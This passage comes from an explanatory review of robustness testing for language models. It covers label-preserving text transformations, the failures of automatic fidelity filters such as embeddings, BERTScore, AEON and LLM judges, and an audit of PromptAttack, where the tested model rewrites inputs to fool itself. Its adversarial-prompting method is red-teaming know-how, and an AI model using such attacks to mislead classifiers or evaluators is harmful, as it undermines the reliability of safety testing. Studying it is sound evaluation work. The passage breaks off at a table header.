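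Appending a sentence is less safe, because the sentence may be relevant in a way the tester didn't notice. Suppose a passage says that a museum opened in 1995, and the question is when it opened. A tester may add "Its new building opened in 2010" as a distraction, but readers could then reasonably disagree about the answer.

Reordering sentences works for a review that lists separate points, such as good acting, a weak script and fine music. It fails when one sentence depends on another. Swapping the sentences in "The first hour is dull. After that, it never stops surprising you" leaves "after that" with nothing to refer to. With a story or a set of instructions, the question may be about the order itself.

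### Paraphrase and back-translation

A paraphrase changes more of the text than the other transformations, so it tests more of the model's language understanding. It also gives the rewriting program more chances to change something that affects the label. In a simple, successful example from Racharak and colleagues, "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" becomes "Is a penguin in Miami commonly found?" The second question is clumsier, but the answer is still no.

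In one of two less successful examples from Xu and colleagues, a reviewer suggests that a filmmaker keep a ski mask, because robbery may be the only way to pay for the next project. In the paraphrase, the mask "may provide the necessary means to finance his next project". This leaves out the robbery, so the insult is easy to miss. GPT-3.5 labeled the paraphrase positive, and it is hard to say whether that is wrong.

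The other example is a complaint that the film *Chelsea Walls* offers nothing interesting and is an endurance challenge. The instruction was to change the sentence's structure, but the rewrite also called the challenge "exhilarating" and praised the film "despite" its lack of interesting elements, so "positive" is a defensible label. The researchers had also asked for a sentence that would receive a different label, which may explain the added praise.

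More precise instructions can help. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked a model to paraphrase benchmark questions while preserving the meaning, avoiding negations and keeping questions as questions. Avoiding negations is sensible because it removes a common source of mistakes. The paper also asked the model to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", which is riskier because it can add information.

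Even a perfect paraphrase may change how hard a question is. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases written by a language model lowered scores much less than typos did, and occasionally raised them. They suggest that models may handle paraphrases well, or that the rewriting may make questions easier by standardizing their language. In the second case, the test would overstate how robust a model is to questions that people write.

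Back-translation produces a paraphrase by translating a text into another language and then back. It can preserve the meaning, for example by turning "The film isn't worth the ticket price" into "The film isn't worth the price of admission". But each translation can lose a distinction that the target language doesn't make. Finnish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so "She thanked him" may come back as "He thanked her". This changes the correct answer to "Who thanked whom?", though it doesn't affect a sentiment label.

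### Negation, presupposition, ambiguity and names

Some features of language, such as scope, cause failures in every family of transformation. A word's scope is the part of the sentence it applies to, and moving the word can change it. "Only the critics liked the ending" means that nobody else liked it, whereas "The critics liked only the ending" means that they liked nothing else. A reordering program may treat the two sentences as equivalent because they contain the same words.

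Negation can also be unreliable when it is supposed to change the answer. Racharak and colleagues state a relation in which adding a negation reverses the output. Their example changes "common" to "not uncommon" in the question about penguins in Miami. But the two negatives in "not uncommon" roughly cancel out, so the answer to both questions is no, and a model that answers both correctly would violate the relation as stated.

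A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "The director has stopped making dull films" presupposes that the director used to make them. If a paraphrase replaces "stopped" with "avoided", the sentence still praises the recent films, so a sentiment label should stay the same. But the answer to "Did the director ever make a dull film?" changes, because the original implies yes and the paraphrase suggests no.

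Ambiguous sentences are a problem because a paraphrase usually has to settle on one reading. "You have never seen a film like this" could be praise or a warning, but the paraphrase "This film is better than any you have seen" is praise. The model's two answers may then differ because the original text had no single correct label.

Names and numbers are safe to change only if the label doesn't depend on them. Racharak and colleagues replace "I'm" with a name, so that "I'm so tired" becomes "Jane is so tired", and expect the sentiment to stay negative. That is reasonable for sentiment, but the answer would change if the task were to identify how the writer feels. Topic classification is harder to judge, because a company's name may be good evidence that an article is about business. Replacing it with an invented name removes some of that evidence, so the tester has to check that the rest of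 the article is still enough to identify the topic.

### A smiley at the end of a review

A prominent example from Xu and colleagues shows how hard it is to decide which additions are harmless. A film reviewer offers "a real deal" on old Enron shares to anyone who believes "any of this". Enron was an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, so the offer is a joke meaning that nobody should believe the film. The dataset labels the sentence negative. The researchers asked for "at most two extraneous characters" at the end of the sentence. The rewriting model added ":)", and GPT-3.5 then classified the sentence as positive.

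The case for treating the smiley as noise is that the reviewer's opinion hasn't changed. The same words still mock the film, and if anything, the smiley makes the ironic reading more likely because it shows that the writer is joking. The task is to classify the writer's opinion of the film, not their mood, and someone can smile while calling a film ridiculous.

But people use smileys to express feeling, so it is odd to call one extraneous in a test of sentiment. A smiley satisfies the instruction only because it consists of two characters. *Emojis Decoded* (2024) removed the emojis from tweets and found that 19.5% of GPT-3.5's sentiment labels changed, along with 18.1% of GPT-4's. Accuracy hardly changed, so this doesn't show that the emojis helped the models. The paper acknowledges that removing an emoji may also change the correct label, in which case adding one may change it too.

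The instructions strengthen this second argument. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "evaluate the sentiment of the given text" without saying that the text came from a film review, and the sentence itself doesn't mention a film. A reader who saw only those instructions and that sentence might take the version with the smiley as a friendly joke about shares.

GPT-3.5 probably made a mistake, because the sarcasm is fairly plain and a smiley fits it well. But if the original had been "The film was okay", a smiley could reasonably have made it positive, so adding smileys doesn't always preserve the sentiment label. To check a case like this, a tester could give both versions to several readers with the same instructions the model received. The tester could also append two characters with no conventional meaning, such as "qx". If the model's answer changes for those as well, the smiley's meaning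 is not the explanation.

The example is also less typical than its prominence suggests. The instruction to add extra characters changed only about 4% of GPT-3.5's correct answers on film reviews, or 6% when the rewriting model also received worked examples, although Xu and colleagues say that a simple emoji can "easily mislead" GPT-3.5.

Whether adding a smiley keeps the label also depends on the task. *False Friends in the Shell* (2026) covers emoticons that resemble programming symbols. A model that writes computer commands may treat such an emoticon as part of the instruction and could delete important data. The user's intention is usually clear here, so adding a friendly emoticon to a request is a fair test. *EMODIS* (2025) tests a harder skill by placing the same emoji in two contexts that give it different meanings. A model that ignores the emoji or always reads it the same way makes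 an error on this test.

### A catalogue of candidate relations

Testers can start from published transformations. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations covering 24 tasks, and each entry lists the change to the input, the expected effect on the output and the task it was proposed for. Sentiment analysis has the most entries (32), followed by question answering (25) and translation (24). These counts don't measure how thoroughly researchers have studied each task, since 20 of the 32 sentiment relations come from a single paper.

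Many entries are variations on word replacement. One replaces any word with a synonym, another replaces only nouns, and a third replaces words only in the premise of an inference task. Cho and colleagues keep them separate because they may find different faults. They may also fail in different ways. As the "sprinting" example shows, a replacement that keeps the label when made in both sentences may change it when made in only one.

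The catalogue is especially useful for metamorphic relations that require a different answer, which a model can't satisfy by giving everything the same label. For example, swapping "before" and "after" in a question should change the answer. Terragni mentions a subtler case, in which the tester swaps two people or things in a sentence. The model should then report the same relationship if it is symmetrical, as in "Ann married Ben", and the opposite one if it is not, as in "Ann hired Ben".

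These relations fail when the change is too small to affect the answer. According to the catalogue, changing the tense of a question should change the answer. This works for "Was Barack Obama president?" and "Is Barack Obama president?", but not for "Was Paris in France?" and "Is Paris in France?". For sentiment analysis, the catalogue has the opposite relation, that changing the tense should not change the label. Both relations are reasonable for typical inputs.

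Two other entries change capital letters. Reversing the case of every letter should leave sentiment unchanged, while putting nouns and adjectives in all capitals should make it stronger, presumably because selective capitals express emphasis and reversed case is just odd formatting. A tester who describes both as "changing capitalization" could easily expect the wrong result.

Each relation in the catalogue has been used for some task, but it may not hold for every text. Before running thousands of tests, it makes sense to apply each relation to a few dozen texts from the intended task and read the results. A tester may find that a relation needs a condition, such as applying the tense change only to questions about temporary facts.

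### Changes that are valid by construction

Some transformations avoid most of these problems because the tester can calculate what happens to the answer. For example, if reordering the options in a multiple-choice question moves the correct option from B to D, the correct letter becomes D, but the content of the answer stays the same. A model that still answers B is now wrong, so the tester has to compare the content of the answers or convert the letters. The tester also has to rewrite or leave out options such as "both A and B" and "none of the above".

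Templates give similar control. Racharak and colleagues describe one from Ribeiro's team that combines a negation, a positive verb and a thing, which produces sentences such as "I didn't love the flight". The tester knows these sentences are negative because of how the template is built. For arithmetic, a template can contain numbers and a formula for the answer. "Coffee costs 3 dollars a cup. How much do 4 cups cost?" has the answer 12, and if the program changes the 4 to 7, it can recompute the answer as 21. The new numbers still have to make sense in the story, and half a passenger or a discount larger than the price might not.

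Templates produce simpler sentences than people write, so a model that correctly classifies "I didn't love the flight" may still misclassify a sarcastic review.

Adding blank space around a question is nearly as safe as reordering the options, except in code or poetry, where spacing can matter. Romanou and colleagues padded questions with spaces, quotation marks or new lines. The largest drop in accuracy, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, was about 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and about 2 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Paraphrases had almost no effect on the small model on average. A tester who starts with formatting changes may therefore find more failures than one who starts with paraphrases, and will have far less trouble showing that they are genuine.

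Rule-based edits can still change the label. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests models that grade the steps of mathematical solutions, using rule-based edits meant to keep the final answer correct. Annotators checked a sample of solutions with extra steps and found the final answer intact in 99.2% of them. Most of the invalid solutions came from attacks on the position of steps, where one step depended on another in a complicated way. A rule for moving steps is valid only if it accounts for all such dependencies.

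### Variants that people write and label

To build a contrast set, a person instead edits a test example slightly, usually so that its correct label changes, and then labels the new version. For *DynaSent* (2020), a sentiment benchmark, people edited sentences in a similar way to make a model misclassify them. In one example, "The team did a great job" became "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted". The edited sentence keeps the praise that a classifier might rely on, but its ending makes it negative.

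Each text in a contrast set has its own label, so the tester doesn't need to assume that an edit preserved the original one. The tester can also detect when both answers are wrong, which a metamorphic test that requires equal labels would miss. However, people have to label the texts, which metamorphic testing was meant to avoid. Editing by hand also limits the set to hundreds or thousands of examples, and the editors may repeat the same few kinds of edit.

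The two methods work well together. A small contrast set can show whether a model responds to edits that change the label, and automatic changes such as padding or reordered options can show, on a much larger scale, whether it ignores edits that don't. Paraphrases and synonym replacements are still useful for testing how a model handles natural variation in wording, but they need closer checking than either of these methods.

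## How automatic fidelity filters measure sameness of meaning

A fidelity filter automatically checks whether a source text and a follow-up text have the same meaning. It computes one or more scores for the pair and keeps the pair only if every score meets its threshold. Some filters count words, some compare lists of numbers that represent the texts, and some use another language model.

A one-word edit can show where several automatic fidelity filters go wrong. Suppose a rewording program changes "happily" to "hardly" in the sentence "I would happily watch this film again with my family". The praise becomes a complaint, so a filter for a sentiment test should discard this pair of sentences.

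### Counting changed words

The simplest filter divides the number of changed words by the number of words in the source. Here the program changed 1 word in 10, or 10%, so a filter with a 15% limit accepts the pair. Counting takes almost no compute and needs no model, but it treats all words alike, so changing "happily" to "gladly" also gives 10%.

A percentage limit also allows more edits in a longer text. At 15%, one word can change in a ten-word sentence and 30 can change in a 200-word restaurant review, which is enough to turn a good review into a bad one.

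The opposite error is to reject a faithful paraphrase because it shares few words with the source. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "people like foreign cars" and "consumers prefer imported cars". The sentences share only the word "cars", so 75% of the words have changed and the pair fails any reasonable limit. BLEU and METEOR, two older scores based on shared words and phrases, rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to the source, though it means something different. A tester who relies on word overlap will discard most real paraphrases, and the remaining test will mostly measure how a model handles small edits.

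These two errors tend to occur together because reversing a sentence usually means changing only one or two words, while restating it means changing many. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured word overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. The film example scores 9/11, or 0.82. In Frias's test sentences, typical reversals scored about 0.72, and complete rewrites that kept the meaning scored about 0.06.

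### Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The formula multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The maximum is 1, for lists that point in the same direction. The method takes little compute because a small model processes each text once and the tester can reuse the source's list for every follow-up.

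Unlike a word count, this score can recognize a paraphrase with few shared words, but it often misses opposites. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) used a popular model called the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare "This movie is so good" with two variants. The version ending in "so bad" scored 0.90, and the one ending in "so tasty" scored 0.89. They attribute this to training, because such models learn largely by predicting text from its surroundings. "Good" and "bad" appear in much the same surroundings, so they end up with similar numbers.

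Newer embedding models have the same weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence, which says that funding for a grant programme "may be available", with two edited versions. The cosine similarity is 0.96 after the harmless insertion of "very well" and 0.98 after a negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most of the general-purpose models it tested failed to score a paraphrase well above a negated sentence.

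Frias audited a working filter of this type, which checks whether a rewritten instruction to an AI agent keeps its meaning. The filter accepts any rewrite with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it accepted all of them. One, which scored 0.96, changed the instruction for patients with chest tightness from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug".

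A higher threshold would not have solved the problem, because the scores of harmful and faithful rewrites overlap almost completely. The harmful rewrites scored between 0.83 and nearly 1, and 15 faithful ones scored between 0.87 and 0.99. For each type of harmful edit, the table shows how often a faithful rewrite scored higher than a harmful one. This proportion would be 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing.

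| Harmful edit | First set of texts | Second set of texts |
|---|---|---|
| "must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| number or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| requirement deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Embeddings did much worse here on changed numbers and weakened obligations than on negation, their best-known weakness. Each figure is based on a handful of short instructions, so the exact values mean little. The pattern is plausible, though, because replacing "must" with "should" barely changes the wording.

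These results don't show that embeddings ignore meaning, because the filter was at a disadvantage: the harmful rewrites shared many words with their sources, and some of the faithful ones shared few. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the best two of nine embedding setups ranked them correctly 79% to 90% of the time. The setup in the audited filter was still close to guessing. The best threshold also shifted with how many words the texts shared, typically by about 0.26 on the cosine scale. A tester who uses both synonym replacement and paraphrase should therefore probably set a separate threshold for each.

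### BERTScore, word by word

BERTScore compares texts one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Zhang and colleagues designed it to grade machine translations against a reference. A language model such as BERT first gives every token its own list of numbers, which depends on the rest of the sentence. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text. For a source *x* and a follow-up *y*, with |*x*| and |*y*| tokens:

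*R* = (1/|*x*|) × the sum, over each token *x*ᵢ, of maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

*P* = (1/|*y*|) × the sum, over each token *y*ⱼ, of maxᵢ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Recall (*R*) falls when the follow-up leaves something out, because a source token has no good match. Precision (*P*) falls when the follow-up adds something. If "The food was good" becomes "The food was good but the waiter was rude", every source word still has a match, so recall stays high, but "waiter" and "rude" lower the precision. *F* combines the two, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for general use.

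For the film example, suppose that the nine unchanged words have a similarity of 1.0 with their counterparts, and that "happily" and "hardly" have a similarity of 0.6. Then:

*R* = (9 × 1.0 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.96

*P* is also 0.96 because the same pairs match in the other direction, so *F* is 0.96 too. Xu and colleagues use a filter that combines a limit on changed words with a minimum BERTScore. A filter of this kind that allowed up to 15% of words to change and required a BERTScore of at least 0.93 would accept the reversed review.

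Real scores will differ from this illustration. Changing one word alters the numbers for the others slightly, so the nine unchanged words would score a little below 1.0. The tenth could easily score above 0.6. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, found that BERT's lists of numbers for "reject" and "accept" have a cosine of 0.846. With that value in place of 0.6, the total would be about 0.98.

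The underlying problem is that the filter averages over words. If one word's score in a text of *n* words drops to 0.6 and the rest stay at 1.0, the average is 1 − 0.4/*n*, which is above 0.93 for any text of six words or more. In a 100-word review, 17 words could change this much before the average fell below the threshold.

Matching can also miss an added negation. Huang and colleagues describe a sentence that contains "not" in its second half. If a program adds another "not" to the first half, the new word can match the old one, so the score stays high.

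BERTScore handles word order better than the older scores. Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words. It ranked a true paraphrase above a false one about 69% of the time, compared with 53% for BLEU. A filter with that error rate would still accept many false paraphrases. BERTScore needs only modest compute, scoring about 190 pairs per second on a single consumer graphics card from several years ago.

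Two optional BERTScore settings can change the result. One gives rare words more weight. This often makes sense, but it could make a negation even harder to detect because "not" is common. The other rescales the score so that unrelated sentences get about 0. If unrelated sentences normally score 0.85, for example, a raw 0.96 becomes (0.96 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or about 0.73. The ranking of pairs stays the same, but a threshold of 0.93 becomes far stricter. A report that gives a BERTScore threshold should therefore also state the model and scaling used.

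### Perplexity as a test of fluency

Some filters also check whether the follow-up reads like normal language. They usually use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, then:

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*N*)

For four words with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product of the inverse probabilities is 64, and the perplexity is its fourth root, about 2.8. The model's average uncertainty per word was the same as for a choice among 2.8 equally likely words. A garbled sentence has a much higher perplexity. The calculation takes one pass through the model.

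Perplexity can't detect a change of meaning, because it is calculated without the source text. For example, "I would hardly watch this film again with my family" is good English whether or not it means the same as the source. Perplexity is still useful for removing sentences that no reader could follow, such as one found by Huang and colleagues, in which "worthy of our respect" had become "costly of our respect". But it also penalizes deliberate typos, so it is a poor choice for testing how a model handles misspelled text.

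### AEON, an early purpose-built filter

In 2022 Huang and colleagues built AEON to judge test cases for language software. They first sampled 500 reported errors from four test-generation methods and asked three people to assess each one. They found that 44% were false alarms because the edit had changed the correct label.

AEON gives each pair a score for meaning and a score for naturalness. To reduce the averaging problem, it locates each changed word and compares a short stretch of about five tokens around it with the same stretch in the source. The meaning score is:

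0.1 × lowest stretch similarity + 0.2 × average stretch similarity + 0.7 × whole-text similarity

If only one word has changed, the stretch around it accounts for 30% of the score however long the text is, whereas in BERTScore one word in a hundred accounts for about 1%.

AEON scores naturalness by hiding each word in turn and using BERT to estimate the word's probability from the text on both sides. It then combines the lowest probability with the average. The naturalness and meaning scores detect different faults. When "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" became "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece", the naturalness score was 0.22, just above the threshold of 0.21. The meaning score was 0.58, far below its threshold of 0.87, so AEON correctly rejected the pair.

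On film reviews, AEON ranked a pair that kept its meaning above one that didn't 82% of the time, compared with 61% for BERTScore. It also had the best average over five datasets, but on pairs of questions it scored 63%, while a measure based on which parts of the tested model became active scored 76%. Filtering with AEON reduced the share of reported errors that were false alarms from 44% to 26%, a substantial improvement for its time.

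### Entailment in both directions

A filter can run an entailment model in both directions and keep the pair only if each text follows from the other. Changing "running" to "sprinting" fails because sprinting entails running, but not the reverse. "I would happily watch this film again" and "I would hardly watch this film again" should fail in both directions.

This is closer to what people mean by sameness of meaning than any of the similarity scores. It takes more computation because the model has to read both texts together, in both orders, and the tester can't reuse earlier results for a source text.

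In practice, the result depends on how well the model recognizes entailment. Frias tried an entailment model on the two sets of instructions used in the audit. It ranked faithful and harmful rewrites correctly 83% of the time on the first set, but only 53% on the second, which came from a separate writing session. The second set had only 40 rewrites, and the uncertainty range is 36% to 71%, so the model may have been somewhat better than guessing. Still, a tester who had tried it only on the first set would have trusted it far too much.

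Even a perfect entailment check would be too strict for many tests. It would reject a harmless change from Denver to San Jose in an airline complaint, because the two versions describe different flights. Questions and commands are also hard to check, because they are neither true nor false and can't entail one another in the ordinary sense.

### Asking a language model

The most flexible filter is a prompt that asks a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. The prompt can include definitions, warnings and worked examples. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a prompt that requires two questions to entail each other, the new question to keep all key information, and both to have the same correct answer. The last condition avoids the difficulty with questions by comparing their answers.

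A model judge can recognize equivalent meaning without shared words. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) compared a judge with an embedding score on short topic descriptions. The judge gave "Pythia" and "Oracle of Delphi" the top score of 5, while the embedding score was 2.73. The judge gave 1 to "Halo" and "Halo Effect in Marketing", which share a word but little meaning, while the embedding score was 3.54.

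However, the examples in a prompt can be inconsistent. The prompt in *FactCorrector* (2026) labels "She bought a red car yesterday" and "She bought a car yesterday" as different because the second omits the colour. It labels "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "A cat is lying on a mat" as the same, although the second omits that the cat is asleep. The two examples therefore don't make clear to the model which details matter.

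Small judges cost less to run but may be unreliable. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used a model with 4 billion parameters to filter paraphrases, with instructions to be strict and watch for negations. The researchers tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. Of the pairs the judge accepted, 64% met the researchers' standard of near-equivalence, and it accepted only 57% of all the pairs that met that standard. Keeping only its very confident answers raised the 64% to 92%, but the judge then accepted just 24 pairs and missed more than 90% of the near-equivalent ones.

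A larger judge model isn't always much more accurate. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared a 4-billion-parameter judge with one almost 60 times as large and found that their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average. But those judges only had to match short answers to reference answers, which is probably easier than spotting one decisive word in a long text.

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on small edits of this kind. Each edit changed one sentence by adding "not", replacing a name, or swapping "and" and "or", and each model rated the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 100. All seven gave negation the lowest average score and the and/or swap the highest, but the scores varied widely between models. For a single sentence and its negation, the average ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for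 GPT-5.6 Sol.

Edits lowered the scores less in longer texts, much as they do with BERTScore. When one sentence in a document of 15 to 19 sentences was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of at least 90, while GPT-4o did so for only 16%. A filter with a threshold of 90 would therefore accept nearly all of these pairs if it used GPT-5.6 Sol and reject most of them if it used GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 also gave lower scores when the edit came early in the document.

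The newer model's high scores may be correct, because the prompt called for a degree of similarity and gave credit for shared topics, and two long documents that differ by one "not" are very similar. With a stricter scoring guide that reserved top marks for complete equivalence, Gemma 4's average for negated documents fell from 81 to 64, but it still put 75% of the and/or swaps in the top band. For a fidelity filter, asking a yes/no question about the property that matters is probably better than asking for a similarity score and choosing a threshold later.

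Aksoy and colleagues also tried a more formal method, in which Gemma 4 listed the facts in each document and a program counted the exact matches. Pairs of identical documents scored only 58 on average, because the model described the same facts differently each time. Comparing a text with itself is a quick test that any filter should pass.

These studies used different texts and measures, so they don't show whether a good entailment model or a good judge is better at catching small edits. The evidence is especially limited for changed numbers, which Aksoy and colleagues didn't test.

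### Why no threshold fits every task

A general similarity score does not depend on the task. Huang and colleagues give the example of "I watched the movie at home, it was nice", with "home" changed to "cinema". The sentiment stays the same, but if the task is to decide whether "I went out for the movie" follows from the text, the correct answer changes from contradiction to entailment. No single threshold can therefore accept the pair for sentiment and reject it for entailment.

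Huang and colleagues therefore set AEON's threshold at 0.87 for sentiment, 0.90 for inference and 0.91 for deciding whether two questions are equivalent. Thresholds also don't carry over between scores. *SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a threshold of 0.60 on a stretched scale, equivalent to an ordinary cosine of about 0.90.

Sometimes no threshold works even for a single task. The Universal Sentence Encoder gave "so bad" a higher score than "so tasty" as a replacement for "so good", so any threshold low enough to accept "so tasty" also accepts "so bad". Frias tested nine embedding setups on two tasks, using five thresholds taken from real software and vendors' advice. The average of the accuracies on valid and invalid pairs never exceeded 70% and was typically about 53%.

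Raising the threshold removes more bad pairs, but it can leave almost nothing to test. Herel and colleagues ran the word-replacement program of Jin and colleagues on 1,000 film reviews, with the Universal Sentence Encoder as its filter. The program changed the classifier's answer in 96% of cases, but after people checked a sample, an estimated 42% of cases both changed the answer and kept the meaning. A stricter version of the program, with higher thresholds and other checks, succeeded on 0.3% of the reviews.

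### Checks designed for one task

A task-specific filter checks only what the label depends on. Herel and colleagues built one by training seven classifiers on labelled data for tasks such as sentiment and emotion, then averaging their embeddings. Because "good" and "bad" lead to different labels in those tasks, the cosine similarity of the two film sentences fell from 0.90 to 0.63, while the similarity for "good" and "tasty" rose to 0.95.

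This helped considerably on long restaurant reviews. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, only about 8% of the apparently successful attacks kept the meaning, although the program changed just 11% of the words. With the new filter, about 42% kept it. The improvement was smaller on offensive tweets, perhaps because the training data included restaurant and film reviews but no task about offensive language.

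A filter can also use simple rules, such as comparing the numbers in the two texts or flagging any pair in which a word like "not", "hardly", "only" or "must" has appeared or disappeared. These rules are fast and easy to inspect, and they target the edits that embeddings are most likely to miss. They will also flag some harmless pairs, such as "not bad" rewritten as "fairly good", so it may be better to send flagged pairs to a person or a stronger judge than to discard them.

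A tester can also give a model the task's instructions and ask whether the correct label is the same for both texts. This filter would accept the change from Denver to San Jose in a sentiment test and reject it in a test about destinations. But it has to do the same task as the model under test, and may make the same mistakes. Suppose a third "z" in "dizzy" leads both to the wrong label. The filter then marks the label as changed and discards the pair, so the test misses a real fault and the tested model looks more robust than it is.

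## Audits in which a model writes its own test inputs

If a filter shares the tested model's weaknesses, the test can miss real errors. The risk is greater when the tested model also writes the reworded texts. In PromptAttack, which Xu and colleagues used in 2023 to produce their reworded film reviews, the tested model rewords each text to cause a misclassification and then classifies the result. The tester needs only access to the model and some labelled texts.

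### What the request contains

The request to the model has three parts:

1. The original text and its correct label. In one example, a reviewer complains that the only excitement comes when the credits roll, and the label is negative.
2. Two conditions for the new text. It must keep the meaning of the original, and it "should be classified as positive". If the task has more than two labels, any label except the correct one will do.
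3. One of nine editing instructions, and an order to return only the new text.

If the input has two texts, the model edits only one of them, such as the premise in an inference task. The tester then submits the edited input in a separate prompt with ordinary classification instructions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains that an earlier answer can bias the new one if it is still in the context.

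PromptAttack needs correct labels for the source texts, so it loses one advantage of metamorphic testing. Those labels make it possible to leave out texts that the model already gets wrong. Nobody labels the new texts, and the test assumes that each one has the same label as its source.

The table lists the nine instructions and how often each one changed a correct GPT-3.5 answer on film reviews. The request in the second version also included five worked examples of the edit.

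| Instruction | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Put typos in at most two words | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| Change at most two letters | 17.8% | 18.9% |
| Add at most two characters at the end | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Replace at most two words with synonyms | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Delete at most two words that add no meaning | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Add at most two neutral words | 21.7% | 33.7% |
| Add a meaningless username | 22.4% | 25.8% |
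| Paraphrase the sentence | 10.4% | 39.2% |
| Change the sentence's structure | 17.6% | 48.9% |

### Same meaning, different class

The two conditions in the request conflict. A sentence that means the same as a negative review is also negative, so "positive" can't be its correct label. Xu and colleagues want a sentence that keeps the review's meaning but that the model will mislabel. But the request doesn't mention a mistake or tell the model that it will classify the sentence itself. A model that takes "should be classified as positive" to mean "should deserve to be called positive" can only compromise, by making the review a little kinder.

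Some of the published examples look like such compromises. The clearest is the rewrite that called an endurance challenge "exhilarating". In another, GPT-3.5 was told to add neutral words to a fragment of a review, "when leguizamo finally plugged an irritating character late in the movie". It added "effectively" before "plugged" and then changed its answer from negative to positive. "Effectively" can be a mild compliment, and the original fragment wasn't clearly negative.

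The model may also ignore the editing instruction. For example, it added "simply" to the review about the dog-sled race when it was asked to replace words with synonyms. That edit was harmless, but PromptAttack doesn't check whether the model made the requested kind of edit. A table of results by type of edit therefore groups them by what the tester requested, which may differ from what the model did.

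The effect of the worked examples also suggests that some rewrites change the label. On film reviews, the examples raised the success rate of paraphrases from 10% to 39%, and of structural changes from 18% to 49%. On the other five test sets, which cover duplicate questions and inference, both kinds of edit succeeded about 6% to 13% of the time, with or without examples. Paraphrasing can easily make a review sound kinder, but a kinder tone rarely affects whether two questions are duplicates. A change of tone seems at least as likely an explanation as GPT-3.5 being worse at judging the sentiment of paraphrases.

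### Nine candidates and a filter

In the main version of PromptAttack, the model writes nine new texts for each original, one per instruction. If several change the model's answer, the program chooses the one with the highest BERTScore, the word-by-word similarity measure described earlier. If none does, it keeps the original text.

The fidelity filter has two thresholds. For a source text *x* and a new text *y*, it applies this rule:

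use *y* if (share of words changed) ≤ τ₁ and BERTScore(*x*, *y*) ≥ τ₂; otherwise use *x*

The limit on changed words, τ₁, is 15% for the first six instructions in the table, which edit characters or words. The last three, which add a username or rewrite the sentence, have no such limit. The BERTScore threshold τ₂ varies by task, from about 0.924 for duplicate questions to 0.938 for one of the inference sets. It is about 0.933 for film reviews.

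The 15% limit conflicts with several of the instructions, which allow edits to two words. A two-word edit passes only if the text has at least 14 words, and in a six-word review the filter rejects even a single typo.

The BERTScore threshold is the only check on paraphrases, and it can accept one that reverses the original meaning. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) compares "The project was a complete success, exceeding all expectations" with a version that calls the project "a complete failure, falling short of all expectations". The pair's BERTScore of 0.964 is above all six of PromptAttack's thresholds, assuming that both teams used the same BERTScore settings. The word limit would have rejected the pair, because two of the nine original words changed, but it doesn't apply to paraphrases. The two instructions that worked best on film reviews when the model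 had examples are therefore among those that the filter checks least.

### What the thresholds measure

Xu and colleagues set each BERTScore threshold to the average score of the texts in AdvGLUE, an older set of perturbed texts that people had helped to filter. Passing such a threshold is weak evidence that a text has kept its label.

If AdvGLUE's scores are spread evenly around their average of 0.933, a filter that uses that average as its threshold would reject about half of AdvGLUE itself, including many texts whose labels people had confirmed. The average also doesn't show how bad texts score, so testing whether 0.933 separates reviews that kept their label from those that didn't would require scoring examples of both. If the two groups overlap heavily, as they did in the audit by Frias, no threshold will work well.

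Xu and colleagues support the filter with five texts that scored below 0.85, all from AdvGLUE++, a later set made by attacking open language models. In one, "Euro-Disney is a theme park outside Paris" became "euro-disney is a theme mungo outside genus". Such examples show that a low score can indicate a ruined text, but not that a high score indicates a sound one, which the filter has to establish.

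Xu and colleagues write that the filter guarantees high fidelity, but neither the 2023 preprint nor the 2024 conference version reports a human check of PromptAttack's texts, so it is unknown how many of the accepted texts kept their label.

### Results with and without the filter

The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. The table gives the average over six test sets.

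| Tested model and source of texts | Without filter | With filter |
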